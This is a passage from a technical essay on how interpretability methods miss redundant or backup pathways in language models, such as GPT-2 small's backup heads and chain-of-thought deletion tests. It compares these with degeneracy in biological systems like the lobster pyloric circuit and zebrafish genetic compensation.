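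This works for the toy network if we treat silence as normal. In the imagined run for the backup case, both parts are silent, while in the run for erasure, a layer cancels something that no other part wrote. But both runs break the rule for how the later part responds to x. Treating silence as normal needs justification, and zero is often an unusual value for a real component.

Another reply is that an output of 0 doesn't need a cause here. Halpern mentions the view that we don't look for the cause of something we expected all along, and under erasure the output is 0 whatever the input. We can therefore distinguish the two systems by changing u from 3 to 5, which changes the backup system's output to 5 but leaves the erasing system's output at 0.

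The problem also shrinks if we ask about a more useful outcome. Researchers seldom care whether a contribution is exactly 0. They might ask why a word received no boost, meaning that y was not above 0. If we hold f at −3 and remove x, y is −3, which is still no boost. So x is not a cause if removal is the only alternative we consider.

Cancellation also explains why we can't always link causes into a chain. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Something similar happened when DeepSeek's distilled model found a planted mistake in its chain of thought and fixed it. The mistake caused the correction, and the model may have needed the correction to answer correctly, but it would be odd to credit the mistake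 with the right answer.

Mueller expects such breaks to be common in neural networks, because many parallel routes connect one part to another. His example is Pythia 70M, a very small model that can continue a numbered list. A circuit found in earlier work on this behaviour contained a feature for the next item in a sequence but nothing that fed into it, because the method kept only parts that affected the final prediction. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target, he found the features the model builds it from, first for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

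### Deleting written steps

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought is also a but-for test, so it can miss a step that mattered when the model could also have answered directly from the question. A researcher with access to the model's internals could freeze or remove that direct route. A researcher who can change only the text has to remove the question, or enough of it to block the route.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used only text, which allowed them to test 16 models, including ones whose weights are secret. They split each chain of thought into sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer, and sufficiency is the share that led to the same answer when the model saw no other sentence from the chain. Some of their results were:

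| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging whether a review is positive | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, same task | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| o4-mini, same task | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5, grade-school maths | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, grade-school maths | 91.3% | 5.7% |

They call chains like GPT-5.4's "decorative". They recognise that a model with several working routes would get the same low score, but they give an argument against this explanation. Suppose a model has k independent routes, each enough for the answer. Deleting one sentence disrupts at most one of them, so they infer:

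necessity ≤ 1/k

They then conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for judging a short review.

This reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% would allow at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are well within that limit. Basu and Chakraborty write the upper limit correctly just before they state the opposite.

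The inequality is also much weaker than it could be, because it equates the share of routes that a deletion disrupts with the chance that the answer changes. If there are two routes and each is enough to produce the answer, breaking one disrupts half of them but never changes the answer. Necessity is therefore zero whenever there are two or more such routes. A measured rate of 0.1% could come from a model that has two routes for nearly every review and a single fragile one for the rest. MiniMax's 37% can't come from three fully sufficient routes on every review, although Basu and Chakraborty interpret it as about three routes.

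The fraction 1/k does appear in a related measure, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes. A candidate cause's responsibility is 1 divided by one more than the number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on it. With k sufficient routes, the other k − 1 must be removed, so each route has a responsibility of 1/k, or 1/2 when there are two routes. But this measures how far a route is from being necessary, not how often deleting it changes the answer.

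One of the paper's examples suggests that having a few sufficient routes to an answer is quite ordinary. For a review that called something "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five short steps, including that "slow" points to a flaw and that the tone is critical. Each step was enough for the answer "negative". The review also stayed in the prompt throughout the tests, so the model could have reached the answer from the review without using any of the steps. When the model was shown one sentence from its chain, it also had the review, so a sufficiency score of 98.2% may reflect the review more than the sentence.

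Necessity rose when the reviews contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models with mostly low scores, necessity was 3% to 18% on reviews with one cue and 28% to 35% on mixed reviews. This would be expected if redundancy kept the scores low, because no single cue settles a mixed review. But the models may instead have relied more on their written reasoning when the task was harder.

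Kimi's maths result fits the argument for 1,000 routes even less well. Kimi was right 96% of the time with a chain of thought and 2% without, so it apparently needed the chain. Yet deleting one sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. By the same argument, there would have to be more than 70 independent routes in chains that averaged five or six sentences. A simpler explanation is that several sentences contained enough information for the model to finish.

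The accuracy figures deserve some caution. Without a chain, Kimi scored between 0% and 3% on judging reviews, where guessing would be right about half the time. A score that far below chance suggests that the test often failed to record Kimi's answers, although Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats and concluded that Kimi can't do the task without written steps.

None of this proves that GPT-5.4 used its written steps. Decorative and redundant steps both have a necessity close to zero, so we can't distinguish them by deleting one sentence at a time.

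### What null and positive results support

If removing a component or sentence changes nothing, the model could produce the output without it, at least under that particular replacement and with the rest of the model able to respond. It may still have helped produce the output, or it may be a backup that would have mattered if something else had failed. Gong and colleagues found that single removals rank GPT-2 small's documented backup heads only a little above other heads, with a score of 0.603 where 0.5 is chance. Their own method, which compares each head's effect before and after removing the name mover heads, scored 0.941.

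A positive result supports a stronger conclusion than a null result. If removing a component changes the output while the rest of the model is free to respond, the component is a but-for cause and also meets the Halpern-Pearl definition. But other causes may have been needed too, and the result doesn't show what the component contributed.

If removing neurons weakens a model's answer, that doesn't prove they carry information specific to the answer. In an experiment on capital cities in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other countries barely changed the answer, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model needed the neurons to be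 active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

Deleting a written step can mislead in a similar way. The model may change its answer because it needed the information in that step, or because the gap made the rest of the argument confusing.

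## Methods for finding pathways that single removals miss

In principle, a researcher could find every hidden cause by testing every combination of components. Each component can be on or off, so testing n components takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs, compared with 144 for removing each head alone and 10,296 for removing each pair. Practical methods therefore test a small selection of combinations, and each method can find only the kinds of redundancy that the combinations it tests can reveal.

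Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers together. This method works only when researchers already have a good guess about which components to group.

### Noising and denoising on logic gates

A simple improvement is to test each component by both noising (corrupting it in an intact run) and denoising (restoring it in a corrupted run). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what each test can detect in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treating the connections into a component as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an additive gate sums them.

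With two inputs, corrupting one and restoring one both lead to a state with a single input on. The tests differ only in what they compare that state with. Noising compares it with both inputs on, and denoising compares it with both off:

| Gate | Both on | One on | Both off | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls, finds the input | No change, misses it |
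| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change, misses the input | Output rises, finds it |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 0 | Output falls, finds the input | Output rises, finds it |

The OR gate is the overdetermined case that Mueller warns about, and the AND gate is joint necessity.

Many automated searches use noising and discard connections as they go, so their results depend on the order in which they test them. Suppose connections A and B feed an OR gate. If the search removes A first, B still produces the output, so the search discards A. Removing B then breaks the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

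Chen and colleagues run both tests and assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an additive gate if both do. The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will look like AND connections. The researchers therefore make both circuits the same size, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

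They tried this on GPT-2 small with the name task and two others, one about years and one about grammatical agreement. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found with noising alone, so the combined search had found more of the alternative pathways. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds, but they reproduced the intact model's output no better. This was expected, because one input of an OR gate is enough to reproduce that output. In the name task, OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same role, while AND gates usually combined different roles.

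Neither test finds a silent backup, though, because its normal output is nothing, and corrupting or restoring that silence has no effect.

### Measuring the interaction

The difference between the two tests is useful in itself. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising measures the denoising effect plus an interaction term. Write Y(M, R) for the output, where M is the component under test, R is the rest of the model, and 1 and 0 stand for the clean and corrupted inputs:

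denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

For a gate in the table with inputs M and R, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for an additive gate.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the denoising effect. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the denoising effect was 2.58 and the interaction was −2.28, which left a noising effect of 0.29. This head ranked first of 144 by denoising and 12th by noising. By contrast, the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so there was little for these heads' restored outputs to act on.

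Across all heads, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 on this task. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 on the task about years in GPT-2 XL. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how far the prompts move the model's internal values, and that it vanishes if later layers respond linearly. The problem can therefore look small in a study that uses very similar prompts.

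A negative interaction doesn't identify which components can replace each other. The four documented backup heads that behave most like name movers all had a negative interaction, but removing the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. Among the other backups, the same removal raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and switched head 11.2 from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

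The effect of a group of heads can also reverse when other heads are removed. Removing the 26 heads of the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much patching one component at a time can miss. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in two components, which has 10 coefficients. If the components are linked linearly, single patches can determine only 7 combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71% undetermined.

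In 185 runs testing real connections in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always gave some information about such interactions. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both components.

Kadu and colleagues also test whether a head's effect depends on an earlier head. They replace the later head's output twice, once with the earlier head intact and once with it changed, and compare the results. When they changed an S-inhibition head, the effect of a given name-mover output changed by a median of only 2.6%. So an effect measured once can still hold when another part of the circuit changes. However, the test uses the same name-mover output both times, while changing an S-inhibition head would normally change that output. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with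 control heads was inconclusive.

Path patching helps researchers learn how two components, A and B, interact by letting a patch affect only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish a case where A affects the output only through B from one where A affects the output directly and B boosts or cancels A's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. The difference matters for self-repair because a component that only cancels A's signal isn't a backup for A.

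### Conditional co-ablation

A silent backup becomes visible only when the components it replaces are missing, so Gong and colleagues remove those first. In their method, conditional co-ablation, the analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the researchers measure how much removing u changes the output with S in place, and again with S gone. The score is the growth:

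score(u) = size of u's effect with S gone − size of u's effect with S in place

The size of an effect is the average squared difference between each token's logit change and the average change. Tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability get more weight. This measure ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Scoring 141 candidates requires 283 runs over the set of prompts, which take seconds on GPT-2 small.

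The case for removing S first rests on a short proof. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is gone. Let b be a backup and n an irrelevant component, both with activity 1, and let the output be:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the term containing b is multiplied by 0, so removing b doesn't change the output. Removing n doesn't change it either. Both have the same activity, and small changes to either don't affect the output. Any score based only on these measurements must therefore rate b and n equally. When q is 0, the output equals b, so removing b lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

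The proof covers perfectly silent backups and scores that evaluate one component at a time, but real backups are easier to detect. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking found the documented backups almost as well as the new method did. However, the ranking also requires the analyst to know the name movers in advance.

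### The interaction sum

The growth has a simple form when there are two components. Write D(p) for the change from removing a primary component p, D(u) for the change from removing u, and D(p, u) for the change from removing both:

interaction(p, u) = D(p, u) − D(p) − D(u)

effect of u with p gone = D(p, u) − D(p) = D(u) + interaction(p, u)

For a primary component p with a silent backup u, D(p) and D(u) are both 0 and D(p, u) is 1. The interaction is 1 because removing p raises u's effect from 0 to 1. If p and u instead each add 1 to a logit, D(p) and D(u) are both 1, D(p, u) is 2, and the interaction is 0. Conditional co-ablation then gives u a score of 0 even if either contribution alone is enough for the right answer, so it can miss overdetermination. It finds overdetermination when the combined effect levels off, as in an OR gate, but the score alone can't distinguish that case from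 a silent backup.

With two primary components, p and q, the growth is the sum of three terms:

interaction(p, u) + interaction(q, u) + interaction(p, q, u)

If a backup acts only when both p and q are missing, its two pairwise terms are zero and all its growth comes from the three-way term. Removing p and q together measures the whole sum without measuring each term separately. In GPT-2 small, a version that used only pairs took 567 runs and worked nearly as well, so most of the useful signal there seems to be pairwise.

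### How well it finds backups

Gong and colleagues report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. AtP*, a corrected gradient method, scored 0.665, the best result among standard importance scores from the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, lower than co-ablation because heads that always matter also ranked highly.

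Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are documented backups, so a score of 0.941 still leaves many false leads. The top eight heads included four of the documented backups, and the top twenty included six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that nobody has documented.

Two checks support the method. First, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for matches to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Using the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average score of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disturbed. Second, they held the normalisation factors at their original values to exclude repair through rescaling, and the score for the name movers rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth while the other heads' average growth fell below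 zero, so rescaling had been making the backups harder to distinguish from other heads.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues had no documented backups to look for in these models, so they tested eight of them on continuing repeated sequences, with each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set. Each method chose ten more heads to remove. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage than removing ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70. However, AtP*, which did not remove the primary set first, averaged 6.86. One Qwen model had a factor of about 22 for both methods, which raised both averages considerably.

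Heads that matter all the time would also do well on this test, so it doesn't establish that the chosen heads were backups. There may have been few backups to find, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads lack replacements. In a more direct test, the score correlated positively in 11 of 12 cases with the repair that individual heads carried out, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

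The main practical limit is that the analyst must supply the primary set. The set needn't be complete, since one of the three name movers was enough for a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. Denoising might help choose the set, because it ranked name mover 9.9 first when noising did not. For a behaviour that nobody has mapped, a mistake in choosing the set would carry over into the search for backups.

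### Correcting gradients

Even one run per component is slow for a model with billions of connections, so many methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. But a gradient measures the effect of one tiny change at a time, so it can miss redundancy just as a single removal can.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how single removals can miss pathways inside one attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both contain the value 1 and ignores a third that contains 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher deletes one of the two attention scores, the softmax moves all the attention to the other position and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher deletes both scores.

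The gradient for one attention score compares the value at its position with the values at the other positions, weighted by the attention they get. In this example, the two useful positions have equal values and the third gets no attention, so the gradient is zero. Edin and colleagues correct this by spreading the attention more evenly when they calculate the gradient. If the original weights were 49%, 49% and 2%, their usual setting would raise the third to about 9%. The difference between the values 1 and 0 then counts for more, and the gradient better reflects what would happen if both scores changed together.

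The method also holds the normalisation factor fixed and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without the halving, the estimate can count the same effect twice. In the paper's example, an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 reduces the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a reduction of 360.

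The method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance circuits of different sizes preserve, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every task. It did about as well as an existing method on a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts. Some of its advantage may therefore come from leaving out components that oppose the answer rather than from finding redundant ones. The attention correction also assumes that all the interacting scores change together, an assumption the researchers call naive.

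Researchers can use gradients to find backup heads by comparing the gradients before and after removing the primary heads. When Gong and colleagues did this with AtP*, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.938, almost matching the score of conditional co-ablation.

Redundancy can also make a component's gradient seem too large compared with the effect of removing it. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked each model's 20 components by gradient size and by the accuracy lost when each was removed. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting model. In sorting, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients but little effect when removed alone, and heads in the last layer showed the opposite pattern.

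Removing one of the components with unexpectedly large gradients lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times the predicted damage, but that divides the loss for the whole group by the average loss for a single member. The published counts suggest three or four such heads per model, so the joint loss would be about four times the sum of the individual losses.

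That is still strong evidence of redundancy, and it complicates the claim that gradients overvalued these components. In sorting, removing the two most "overvalued" components lowered performance by 25 points on average, compared with 14 for the two most "undervalued" ones, though the results varied widely. The gradients may have been partly right, and the single removals may have understated the importance of the early heads.

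### Could these methods test written reasoning?

None of the papers presenting these methods reports using them on written reasoning steps. Edin and colleagues come closest, since they also use their corrected gradients to score the words of a prompt. The same calculation should need little modification to score the words of a chain of thought.

Basu and Chakraborty's necessity and sufficiency tests resemble noising and denoising. On reviews, GPT-5.4 shows very low necessity and very high sufficiency, which is what an OR gate would produce. But denoising has to start from a condition in which the model fails, so a proper test would also have to remove the review from the prompt.

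Conditional co-ablation could also work on text. In the triangle problem, the primary set might be the sentence that gives the hypotenuse as 13. A researcher would measure the effect of deleting each of the other sentences, then repeat the measurements with the primary sentence also deleted, making the model answer immediately each time. If the line "5² + 12² = 169" mattered only when the primary sentence was missing, it would be a backup in the written reasoning. The side lengths in the question should also be tested as possible backups, because the model may be able to work out the hypotenuse from them without writing any steps.

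## Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Biologists also remove parts and often find that little changes. When researchers deleted the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* one at a time, about 90% of the deletions were not lethal. In some cases another gene may have taken over the missing gene's function, and in others the missing gene may not have been needed under laboratory conditions.

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished two ways a system can survive the loss of a part. Under redundancy, identical parts do the same job, so a spare can replace the lost one. Under degeneracy, which does not imply decline here, structurally different parts do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others.

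The genetic code is degenerate. Cells read genes in three-letter groups called codons, and six codons stand for the amino acid leucine. Exchanging one of these for another leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. But *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) cites work on bacteria in which a change in the environment made such codons yield different amounts of protein. The paper also gives an example from the brain, where several groups of neurons can drive the same movement and one pathway can take over if another is damaged.

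Biologists don't all use "redundancy" and "degeneracy" this way. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) note in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that some treat them as synonyms, while others call related genes redundant if they can back each other up. Related genes usually differ somewhat, so Edelman and Gally would probably call many of those cases degenerate.

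### Measuring the difference

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a formula for each notion in 1999. Both formulas use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A researcher disturbs a set of parts at random, leaves the others alone, and measures how much the output reveals about the disturbance. For a system of n parts, let a₁ be the average result for single parts, a₂ the average for pairs and so on, and let M be the result for all n parts together:

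redundancy = n × a₁ − M

degeneracy = (a₁ − M/n) + (a₂ − 2M/n) + … + (aₙ − M)

Redundancy is high when the parts' separate influences add up to much more than their joint influence. Degeneracy is high when small sets of parts have more than their proportional share of influence. With two parts, degeneracy is half of redundancy, so an example that distinguishes the two measures needs at least three parts.

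Take three light switches, where flipping a switch toggles every lamp it is wired to, as on a staircase with a switch at each end. Setting one switch at random produces 1 bit of information:

| Wiring | One switch (a₁) | Two switches (a₂) | All three (M) | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three switches control one lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
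| One controls lamp A, one controls lamp B, one controls both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + 0 = 1. Any two of these switches can produce every combination of the two lamps, so the system can lose any one switch. The switch for both lamps can replace the switch for lamp A, but it also changes lamp B. This system has half the redundancy of the single lamp and the same degeneracy.

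Adding a fourth switch to each system makes redundancy and degeneracy rank the two systems in opposite orders. If the new switch controls the single lamp in one system and lamp A in the other, the single-lamp system has more redundancy (3 against 2) but less degeneracy (1.5 against about 1.83).

The formulas compare the effects of parts, not their structure. Even the three interchangeable switches on one lamp have a degeneracy of 1, so a positive score doesn't prove that the parts differ.

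Both measures also have practical limits. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 parts has more than 10³⁰ subsets to test for degeneracy, and that the redundancy formula gives a total without identifying the redundant parts. They propose a measure based only on the wiring diagram. It is the largest share of connections that one could delete without changing which parts each part can influence, or whether that influence is positive or negative.

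That measure suits maps of genes and proteins better than it suits transformers. If each of a transformer's 12 layers feeds every later one, there are 66 connections, but the 11 between neighbouring layers are enough to link them all. If the measure ignored the direction of influence, it would count the other 55 connections (83%) as redundant before any training.

Researchers have applied the 1999 degeneracy measure to small simulated neural networks, first abstract ones and later ones with realistic models of how neurons fire. Kocaoglu and Alexander applied it to random networks of ten on-off elements, which biologists use to model genes that regulate one another. At first, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, because an isolated element never changed and the measure can't distinguish an output that stays constant because it is robust from one that nothing reaches. When they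 gave every element a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered average degeneracy, as expected.

Some individual networks had negative scores, which have no clear biological meaning. The researchers estimate that a network of 100 elements would need about 10³⁰ simulated steps. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and their outputs are long vectors, so calculating its degeneracy directly is infeasible. The three name movers and eight documented backups have only 2,047 subsets, so the calculation would be more realistic for those 11 heads.

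In these simulations, the measure peaked when about half of the elements were disturbed and 10–20% of the connections were cut. Kocaoglu and Alexander suggest that with less damage, the primary structures stay intact and hide the alternatives. Conditional co-ablation removes the name movers first for the same reason.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

A small group of neurons in lobsters and other crustaceans produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves muscles at the back of the stomach. Three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire in bursts in that order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit must be tuned to produce this rhythm.

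They simulated a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to override the receiving neuron. The researchers also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different internal properties. Together these choices gave:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15 features.

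These working circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so none of those six is necessary in every working circuit. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was tested at strengths up to 100 nanosiemens but exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of working circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

To apply a stricter standard, the researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and looked for circuits within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, and most synapses still varied over the whole functional range.

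Many combinations of parameters work, but the values have to suit one another. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the full test, and circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed.

The comparison with language models needs care because Prinz and colleagues found many circuits that each produce the rhythm, while GPT-2 small's backup heads are all in one model. A working lobster circuit might have only one way to produce its rhythm and fail if it lost any part. A closer parallel would be several separately trained language models that all complete "Mary and John" sentences correctly but use different mechanisms.

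Circuits that behave alike can still respond differently to damage. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms. Each model has 34 conductances, which set how easily current flows, with 27 in the neurons and seven at the synapses. The study changed these values at random over increasingly wide ranges, up to between zero and double their original values, and counted how often the rhythm survived. The models differed in how much change they tolerated, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes within neurons than to changes at synapses.

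### When the method of disabling a gene matters

Geneticists can mutate a gene so that an animal never makes the working protein, or they can leave the gene intact and reduce the amount of protein made from it. In zebrafish, they can reduce the protein by injecting a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that blocks the RNA copied from the gene.

Knocking down a zebrafish gene with a morpholino often gives different results from mutating it. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse Genetic Screening Reveals Poor Correlation between Morpholino-Induced and Mutant Phenotypes in Zebrafish*, compared published morpholino defects with a large collection of mutants and found that about 80% of the defects did not appear in the mutants.

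Morpholinos may simply have harmful side effects. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) tested this explanation on *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Fish injected with the morpholino had severe blood vessel defects, while mutants had no obvious ones. The researchers then injected the mutants with the same morpholino. If side effects had caused the defects, the morpholino should have harmed the mutants as much as normal fish, but the mutants were less sensitive to it.

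Several other genes were also more active in the mutants, but not in the injected fish. Supplying the products of some of these genes to injected fish reduced their defects. This is good evidence that the *egfl7* mutants compensated for the loss of the gene, though side effects may still explain many of the other mismatches.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) found in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* that, in the zebrafish and mouse genes they studied, cells broke down the faulty RNA made from a mutated gene, which increased the activity of related genes. Mutations that stopped the gene from making any RNA did not trigger this response and caused more severe defects. The cells were therefore responding to the faulty RNA, not to the missing protein, so a more complete deletion could do more harm partly because it left no RNA to trigger the compensation.

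Ablation results similarly depend on the method, since replacing a head's output with zeros can have a different effect from replacing it with an average. The question of what triggers the backup also applies to language models, since most of GPT-2 small's backup heads seem to respond to something other than the loss of the name movers' direct support for "Mary".

The mechanisms are very different, though. A mutant fish changes the activity of its genes as it develops, while an ablated transformer keeps the same weights and its later layers respond within a single run. Deleting a head and then training the model further would be closer to what happens in the mutants.

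### Describing a system with many solutions

No single list of synapse strengths explains how lobsters in general produce the pyloric rhythm. Biologists can instead say that PD, LP and PY fire in that order, repeating roughly every one to two seconds. That description fits every working circuit but doesn't explain how any of them produces the rhythm.

Researchers can also state the conditions under which parts are interchangeable. For the genetic code, they could list the codons for leucine and add that these may stop being equivalent under stress. For GPT-2 small, they could say that three heads do most of the copying in the intact model, and that other heads copy more when those three are missing.

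Prinz and colleagues describe the population of working circuits, including what its members share (a weak synapse from LP to PY) and what can vary. Averages are a poor substitute for this description because a circuit built from the average value of every parameter may not work, just as the average of points on a circle lies off the circle. Researchers could similarly train the same language model design many times and report which mechanisms recur. This would help explain how such models tend to complete names, but not which heads a particular model used for one answer.

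### Are backup heads redundant or degenerate?

GPT-2 small's backup heads are not copies of its name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model, and another, head 11.2, reduces the model's preference for the correct name until the name movers are removed.

These differences fit the definition of degeneracy only if removing the name movers counts as one of the conditions. The case would be stronger if the backups also did useful work on ordinary text. The name-task studies don't settle whether they do. Wang and colleagues chose heads with no other role in the name circuit, which doesn't show what those heads do elsewhere. Researchers could remove each backup while the model reads many kinds of text, and look for passages where the backup matters and the name movers don't. Such passages seem likely to exist, though this is a guess based on the model having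 only 144 heads for everything it writes.

Removing several parts together can't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy either. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) write in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* that degeneracy accounts for cases where combined brain lesions do more harm than the sum of separate ones. GPT-2 small shows this pattern when both its name mover heads and their backups are removed. But two identical parts, each sufficient for the job, would also produce this pattern.

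Sajid and colleagues also define the terms differently, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the 1999 formulas. They treat the brain as forming beliefs about what causes its sensations. Degeneracy is the uncertainty in those beliefs, and redundancy is the effort of forming them, which the brain should minimise.

In language models, the two routes from Dallas to Austin look degenerate, because they give the same answer to the ordinary question but should give different answers if someone edits the model to place Dallas in California. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found is closer to redundancy, since one layer writes nearly the same signal as the layer before it. Haiku's two addition pathways are neither degenerate nor redundant, at least as a pair, because one can't replace the other.

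The analogy is weakest in explaining why backups exist. Animals lose cells and inherit mutations, while a deployed network normally runs with all its attention heads working. But biologists don't assume that every backup evolved as insurance. Natural selection directly favours tolerance of mutations only under restrictive conditions, including large populations and high mutation rates, that are found mainly in some viruses and microbes. In other organisms, that tolerance may be a by-product of coping with varied environments.

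Language models also face varied conditions because they process different kinds of text. An attention head retained for its own function could compensate for another head, even if no heads had failed during training. A head that served only as a spare would have contributed nothing to ordinary predictions. Degeneracy is therefore a more plausible explanation for self-repair than pure redundancy, though this doesn't rule out the other proposed causes.

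*Degeneracy* (2010) recommends degeneracy as a design principle for engineered systems, partly because it makes them robust. Parts that differ are less likely to fail for the same reason. Degeneracy also makes a function harder to disable. Some cancer drugs block a receptor that triggers tumour growth, but the tumour can keep growing through other, unaffected receptors. Similarly, deleting the three name movers from GPT-2 small doesn't fully disable their function, because other parts of the model can carry it out.

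## Whether the number of pathways depends on how the model is described

To count the pathways a model used to reach an answer, researchers must first decide whether to divide the network into neurons, attention heads, layers or learned features, and which of these to group together. If they report two pathways, that number may be a fact about the network or a result of those choices.

Suppose that attention heads A and B read the same word and write the same vector, each adding 1 to a score that must reach 1. Counted separately, they overdetermine the answer, because removing either head changes nothing. But later layers read only the total, so one could also describe the heads by their sum and their difference:

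s = a + b

d = a − b

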